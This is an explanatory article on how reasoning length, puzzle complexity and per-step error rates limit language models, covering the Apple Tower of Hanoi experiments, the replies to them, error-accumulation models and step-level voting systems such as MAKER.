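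Feng and colleagues also describe a selection test as causal evidence. From 64 answers to each question, they picked the one whose chain had the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. This is a useful way to choose an answer, but it doesn't change the chains, so it can't establish what made some chains better than others.

None of these studies measures the shortest chain that would have worked. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) comes closer by stopping each chain at the first point from which the model would answer correctly, which requires knowing the answer beforehand. Accuracy was higher than with the full chains, so some models had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Several models also needed little or no written reasoning for many questions on which they wrote a lot.

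### Tasks that models complete without writing anything

Some researchers measure how much a model can do without a chain of thought. They usually report a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon for ordinary use, which allows written reasoning, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

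Time horizons are much shorter without written reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on mathematics problems at 3.5 minutes, and estimated that the horizon doubles every nine months. The minutes are approximate because a language model estimated how long the problems would take people.

If that trend had continued, the figure for September 2026 would have been about seven minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from that month, puts the model's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Progress may have sped up, but the tests used different tasks.

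The Astra estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model would fail ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to show where its ability runs out. Using only the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. Adding the imaginary benchmarks reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes instead. For tasks that Astra completes 80% of the time, the horizon with the imaginary benchmarks was about a minute and a half.

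The time a person takes on a task is also a poor measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. Without writing anything before its answer, Astra got 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, which depend heavily on knowledge, but solved only 31% of the Sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar number grid. It also followed up to ten lookups in a row without a mistake. This doesn't conflict with the proofs about pointer chasing, because a network with many layers can do a fixed number of lookups in one pass.

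Meaningless text also helped. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics question, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had tried rows of dots and found almost no benefit.

The trade publication Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers repeatedly as looped transformers do. A thousand reasoning tokens from Astra may therefore involve much more sequential computation than a thousand from an older model.

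## Puzzle tests whose solutions grow exponentially

Short chains are enough for majority, triplet matching and reachability, so tests on these tasks cannot show what a model does when a task requires an exponentially long text. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length each time its size increases by one. The models failed at fairly small sizes, and researchers have since disagreed about what the failures mean.

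### Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes. All the discs start on peg 1, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disc at a time from the top of one peg to another, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on peg 3. Grinberg (2026), in *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics*, gives this solution for three discs, here called S, M and L for small, medium and large:

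| Move | Disc | From peg | To peg | Peg 1 | Peg 2 | Peg 3 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 1 | 3 | L M | | S |
| 2 | M | 1 | 2 | L | M | S |
| 3 | S | 3 | 2 | L | M S | |
| 4 | L | 1 | 3 | | M S | L |
| 5 | S | 2 | 1 | S | M | L |
| 6 | M | 2 | 3 | S | | L M |
| 7 | S | 1 | 3 | | | L M S |

The first three moves put the two smaller discs on peg 2, the fourth takes the largest disc to peg 3, and the last three put the smaller discs on top of it. The same plan works for any number of discs, so if mₙ is the number of moves for n discs, mₙ = 2 × mₙ₋₁ + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves for one to five discs, and 2ⁿ − 1 in general.

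No other plan is shorter, because the largest disc has to leave peg 1 and can only do so when all the other discs are together on another peg. Getting them there takes at least mₙ₋₁ moves, and getting them back on top of the largest disc takes at least as many again.

Choosing each move is easy, though, and requires no planning ahead for any n. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disc, always cycling through the pegs in the same order (1, 3, 2, 1 if n is odd, and 1, 2, 3, 1 if n is even). On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

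### The Apple experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of lettered blocks.

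The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even one longer than necessary.

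On small puzzles, models without a reasoning mode did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all of them:

| Puzzle | Growth of the shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 to 8 discs (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
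| River Crossing | roughly linear | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | roughly linear | by 30 blocks |

In Tower of Hanoi, the models usually made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. With 12 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made almost no difference.

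The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then fell as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. The fall was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit, since the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. However, the count covers only the reasoning before the answer, and a solver who knows the procedure doesn't need to reason more about a larger Tower of Hanoi. On large puzzles, models often went straight to the final list of moves, and we cannot tell this apart from giving up by the token count alone.

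### Room for the answer

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. According to its acknowledgements, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen first objects that the models may have run out of room for their answers, or stopped because they expected to run out. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

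An early version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The text would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and the 64,000-token limit would allow only six or seven discs, close to where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, the limit allows up to 12 discs, which take about 41,000 tokens; 13 would take about 82,000. Eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens, a twenty-fifth of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and now argues that models misjudge how much they can write.

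This may explain some unfinished answers, but not the early mistakes. A model that stops on purpose leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas the simulator found wrong moves early in the solution. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the objection for very large puzzles and removed puzzles with more than 12 discs when they revised their paper.

Two later studies also kept output limits from affecting the results. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the one-pass test with up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, but accuracy still collapsed. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) left out any puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit within a model's output limit, so it stopped at eight discs for models that can write 32,000 tokens.

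Another possible cause is the random choice of tokens, which could introduce a mistake into any long list. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its top-scoring token. It then failed at eight discs. With random choices, it had solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original tests included such puzzles and marked models as failing them. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

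*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model easily solved puzzles with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the Apple paper's models had failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

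The 100-pair puzzle has a long but simple solution. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, which takes 99 trips over and 98 back. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no move breaks the rules. With five pairs and a boat that holds three people, there are few valid solutions, and the solver has to search for one.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 discs. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all wrote the function with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

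The program can be very short because it is recursive. To move n discs, it calls itself to move n − 1 discs out of the way, prints one move, and calls itself again to put the n − 1 discs on top.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one is not evidence that a model can carry out the steps. They compare writing a program to using software in an exam that requires students to integrate by hand. This is a fair defence of their test, but it limits what the test can show. A model that writes a correct program has described the solution completely and exactly, so its failure to write out 255 moves is a failure of execution rather than evidence that it lacks a method.

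In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues tested models with and without tools on 44 kinds of task. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower, and that of the smaller GPT-5-nano was 43.95% lower.

### Whether length measures difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues measured complexity by the minimum number of moves. Lawsen objects that this confuses the work of writing a solution with the difficulty of finding it. Hanoi solutions are long, but each move takes a fixed amount of thought. In Blocks World, a short solution is easy to find, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. The prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, called for the shortest sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

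The Apple results support this objection. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed on River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that needed far fewer. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in training data. They now use the number of moves mainly to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

Exponential growth did not cause the collapse, since accuracy fell in all four puzzles and only one has exponentially long solutions. It does affect how sudden the fall looks. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy that declines gradually with the number of moves will seem to drop sharply when plotted against the number of discs.

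A Tower of Hanoi answer is long only because the question asks for every move. The disc that moves at step k depends only on how many times k can be divided evenly by 2. One million can be divided this way six times, so the millionth move of a 20-disc puzzle shifts the seventh-smallest disc. A model can work this out in a few lines, without listing the previous 999,999 moves.

### Solving the puzzle a few moves at a time

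Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the puzzle into short requests, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, which suggests that long answers were not the only problem. But with only ten attempts at each size, even ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

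In another test, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This worked worse, and failures began at only four discs. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, and they kept using many tokens.

Su and colleagues gave the models even more help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without a reasoning mode, made one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models could see all their earlier moves. Yet accuracy collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions, and with eight discs, about 40% of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

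One reason may be that continuing from the middle of a puzzle is a different task from reciting a solution from the beginning. The solver first has to work out what the current position requires, especially after a wrong turn. This takes one check per disc, from the largest to the smallest:

- The largest disc's target is peg 3.
- If a disc is on its target, the next smaller disc has the same target.
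- If it isn't, the next smaller disc has to get out of the way, so its target is the peg that is neither the larger disc's position nor its target.
- After checking every disc, the solver moves the smallest one that is not on its target.

With eight discs, this takes only eight easy checks, so the failures still point to a weakness in these 2025 models. But none of these set-ups gave the models a rule for choosing the next move from any position.

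### Tests from 2026

In *LEAD* (March 2026), Pushkin and Abbé did supply the strategy. They also sent the model a new request for each move, containing only the rules, the strategy and the current position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini got no step wrong in more than 8% of attempts. When errors are this rare and vary between attempts, software can remove most of them by asking several times and taking the most common answer. A similar system had already completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

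Checker Jumping was harder, even though its solutions are much shorter for the same n. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so voting confirmed the mistake. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort and with voting, had these success rates over 50 runs:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
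| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Solved | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 288 moves but none with 255, the same number of moves as an eight-disc tower, so length was not the obstacle. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out eight moves ahead before choosing whenever the votes disagreed. Success rose to 100% for 13 to 16 checkers and 80% for 17. The hard steps also differed between models, so the puzzle alone did not determine them.

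Memorised solutions could make a model look better at Hanoi than it is. To prevent this, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) labelled ten discs in random order and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating.

The widest of these tests is Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. In April 2026 they reported results for six models on nine families of puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty. Some examples:

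| Puzzle | Solved by all six models | Solved at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | levels 1 and 2 | level 4 by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 only |
| Measuring water with two jugs | levels 1 to 3 | level 4 by Gemini 3 Pro only, level 5 by none |
| SAT | levels 1 and 2 | up to level 6 by GPT-5 Pro |
| Rubik's Cube | levels 1 to 3 | level 6 by DeepSeek V3.2 only |
| Sudoku | none | level 1 by GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 only |

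GPT-5 Pro had the best overall score, about 80%, but failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which two weaker models passed. Skill at one puzzle evidently did not carry over to the others.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that reasoning collapses beyond a threshold in each task, but their results are hard to compare with earlier ones. They describe the levels in general terms, such as "deep recursion", without giving the number of discs at each. They also count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete when the token budget runs out, so the problem of output limits arises again. One of the six models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old by then. None of these tests includes OpenAI's later GPT-6 models.

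### Following a procedure and searching for an answer

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and a SAT formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible combinations of values. A known rule gives every move in the Hanoi puzzle, but no method can shorten the list. SAT differs because most of the work is search, which a better method could shorten.

A Hanoi test therefore measures how accurately a model carries out a long procedure it has already learned. A transformer with suitable weights can carry out the procedure step by step, so complexity theory does not predict failure at eight discs. The failures are evidence about particular models and prompts, and better models or better ways of dividing the work can remove them. A model that could write out the 20-disc solution perfectly might still be poor at searching.

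The SAT puzzles in Utsho and colleagues' test do require search, but GPT-5 Pro's success on six levels of unstated size doesn't show how quickly the reasoning lengthens as the puzzles grow. Small formulas can also be easy. A direct test would use formulas built to be hard, add variables a few at a time, and count the reasoning tokens in the correct answers.

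## How errors accumulate over many steps

In the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move spoils the whole answer, so a model has to be right hundreds of times in a row. The simplest account of its failures assumes that every step has the same probability ε of being wrong, and that a mistake at one step has no effect on the others. A chain of T steps then contains no mistakes with probability

(1 − ε)ᵀ.

Suppose a model gets 1% of its moves wrong:

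| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Accuracy collapses at seven or eight discs, about where it did in Apple's tests, although this imaginary model is equally good at every move.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives ε ≈ 0.693 / T. A 20-disc puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, so a model needs an error rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷, or one wrong move in 1.5 million, to have an even chance of a perfect answer. Each additional disc doubles T and so halves the permitted error rate. A model with a tenth of the error rate could therefore handle only about three more discs.

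The formula depends on the number of steps, not on why there are so many. An algorithm that takes n³ steps also needs a million at n = 100, and a model would have to be just as reliable to carry it out.

### Whether a chain can recover

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used compounding errors to explain why language models failed at long multiplication and logic puzzles. They broke each task into elementary operations, such as multiplying two digits or adding a carry, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on solutions written out this way. The model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They also distinguished errors made by a wrong operation on correct inputs from errors carried forward by a correct operation on wrong inputs. Errors carried forward were usually more common.

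They then proved a bound for tasks that apply the same operation n times. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n applications, and let c be the highest chance that one step turns a wrong value back into the right one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers chains that were right and stay right, and the second covers chains that were wrong and recover. As n grows, the bound approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the chance of a right answer ends up at about 9% or less. If c is 10% instead, the bound approaches 91%.

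So the conclusion depends on c. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never revisits earlier steps, but a model that checks its work may recover far more often, in which case the bound no longer predicts failure. The proof also uses no property of transformers. Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any system that performs the steps with some error, which would include a person with pencil and paper.

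Even in Dziri and colleagues' own data, an error in the working did not always make the final answer wrong. When models correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their solutions contained at least one error in the working. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the products.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) presents exponential decay as an inherent limit on long chains. However, its proof assumes that every step loses a fixed share of the useful information, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

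Recovering from errors makes the chain longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the independent-error formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest chain it can complete with probability s has about

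H = ln s / ln p

steps. At even odds, raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 693. A gain that hardly shows on a test of single steps can make tasks ten times as long achievable.

To test this, they designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user supplies a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the task without writing any reasoning, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

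The error rate rose during the task. To test whether the growing length of the text alone caused this, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When they corrected every earlier total, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals increased. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to the last total it had given, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

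Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches models to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained mistakes.

Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the model may work out each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped a model without reasoning, which fits the second explanation. Asking models to check the previous total at every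 turn was less successful, because some ran out of context sooner and others made mistakes in the checking.

Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single response. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, these were the longest lists that models from 2025 added correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Numbers added | Implied error per step |
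|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, GPT-5's error rate was still about 155 times too high for an even chance of completing a million-step chain without an error, though adding numbers is a different task from moving discs.

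Mistakes also cluster in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. In Vending-Bench, where a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens, most runs by capable models make a profit. But according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of bad decisions and rarely gets out. If errors were independent, the runs would vary much less. The breakdowns had no clear link to the context window filling up.

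### A curve fitted to 200,000 prompts

The constant-error formula also fits badly on simple repetitive tasks, according to *A model of errors in transformers*. The study proposes a different curve, based on the idea that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the length of a text. The model's internal numbers then deviate from their ideal values in q independent directions, where q is usually a small number. The deviation in each direction follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task length c. The answer is right if the largest total deviation during the task stays below some threshold. The accuracy is then

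a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise, Γ is the gamma function (a smooth version of the factorial) and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled discs, the best fit was r = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and q = 3. The next table compares this curve with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 moves:

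| Moves requested | Fitted curve | Constant independent error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 400 | 3% | 30% |

The fitted curve stays close to 100% for longer than exponential decay would, then drops much faster. A model can therefore look flawless on short tasks and fail on tasks only four times as long. At very great lengths, the fitted curve falls more slowly than exponential decay because it falls as a power of c.

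The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts in all, and it matched most of the results closely. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula worked again.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The curve is flexible because each of the 24 combinations of task and model has its own values of r and q. A version in which the deviations grow with the square root of c fits equally well on average, so the data do not establish how the inaccuracies add up.

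The theory suggested labelling each digit in the prompt with its place, which should help if attention strays to the wrong digits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, the labels raised the length at which it got about 60% of answers right from roughly 7 digits to 16.

### Voting on every step

A chain can be much more reliable than the model that produces its steps. Software can request the same step several times and accept an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each response is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong responses agree with one another. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image.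 The right answer therefore wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99%, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead, k | Error per step after voting | Perfect answers over 2²⁰ − 1 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

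A lead of four takes just over four responses per step on average. Because the error shrinks exponentially with the lead k, the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T, and the total number of responses grows like T × log T. The responses for one step can be generated in parallel, so voting adds little delay.

The software has to hold the vote after every step. If the model wrote 1,000 steps before each vote, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the rest would contain so many different mistakes that hardly any two would match.

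### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system, MAKER, sent a separate request for every move. Each request contained the rules, the standard procedure, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. No request included the earlier reasoning, so self-conditioning could not build up.

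The researchers first measured how often different models got single moves wrong. Small models without a reasoning mode were about as accurate as more advanced ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the commercial models tested, but gpt-4.1-mini's much lower price gave it by far the lowest expected cost for the whole task. The error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of discs increased. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that its errors were close to independent.

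For the full puzzle, they required a lead of three votes and discarded any response that had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. The long responses were too rare to change the average much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

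The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only the minimum of three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. In that position the top disc on the third peg was disc 2, and many responses wrongly gave it as disc 14, which was at the bottom.

kenhuangus, in *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System*, puts the estimated cost at $3,500, or a third of a cent per move, although the post gets the name of the model wrong. The number of tokens was enormous. At three responses per move and at least 250 or so tokens per response, the system generated roughly 800 million tokens or more, about 80 times as many as a plain list of the moves would take. Almost all of that was reasoning that the software discarded as soon as it had the next position.

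MAKER shows that a language model can execute an exponentially long procedure far beyond eight discs if software keeps each request short and corrects random errors, which answers one question about the Apple experiments. But MAKER is a system built around a model, so its success does not show that gpt-4.1-mini could write the solution in one response.

### Errors that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé found a few hard steps in Checker Jumping where it was not. Suppose a model makes no errors on 254 steps but gets one other step wrong 60% of the time. Its average error rate is 0.24%, and without voting it completes the chain correctly 40% of the time. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers that to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. If the same average error were spread evenly over all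 the steps, voting would make success almost certain.

At the hard steps in Checker Jumping, where the decisions were not difficult, the models usually chose a legal, sensible move but then copied the new position wrongly. When copying a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Such slips are less likely in the Tower of Hanoi because every disc has its own number.

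The same step could become easy when the model approached it from further back. In a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when the request began there, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. The LEAD system uses this by combining predictions from several starting points whenever votes on a step disagree. For o4-mini, the improvement came at a price:

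| Checkers of each colour | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Solved with LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| Tokens with voting | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Tokens with LEAD | 3.8 million | 5.6 million | 7.0 million |

Extreme decomposition can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, since it removes context that would have helped.

It is also impossible when nobody can describe the state of the task briefly. A Hanoi position is a list of 20 numbers, and the next move depends only on that list and the previous move. In a long mathematical argument or a large programming project, the next step may depend on any earlier decision. If the software leaves something important out of the description, every response is generated without it, and the votes may agree on the same mistake.

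MAKER also counts two answers as votes for the same thing only if they match exactly. Two correct lines of a proof can use different words, so voting on proofs would require judging which lines mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong. Where software can check a step directly, voting is unnecessary and even a poor model may be good enough. If 10% of responses are right, 50 independent attempts include at least one right response 99.5% of the time.

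Finally, someone has to know the procedure in advance. Meyerson and colleagues included the procedure in every prompt and say that they tested execution, not the ability to find a strategy. In a small follow-up experiment, the model also had to decide how to divide a multiplication into parts, with votes on the proposed divisions. It reached 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones, but this task requires much less than finding a strategy for an unfamiliar problem.

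### The cost of reliability and the cost of length

Making a chain reliable can take little extra computation, even when the chain is extremely long. The next table assumes independent errors at a rate of 1% per move and a 95% target probability of a perfect solution. It also assumes that the system makes one move per second, with all votes on a move run in parallel.

| Discs | Moves | Required lead in votes | Time |
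|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,023 | 3 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 4 | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7 | 35,000 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | 37 billion years |

Increasing the number of discs from 20 to 40 multiplies the number of moves by about a million, while the number of votes per move less than doubles. At a third of a cent per move, the cost would rise from $3,500 to about $3.7 billion, even without the additional votes. Even a model that never made a mistake, and so needed no votes, would have to make every move.
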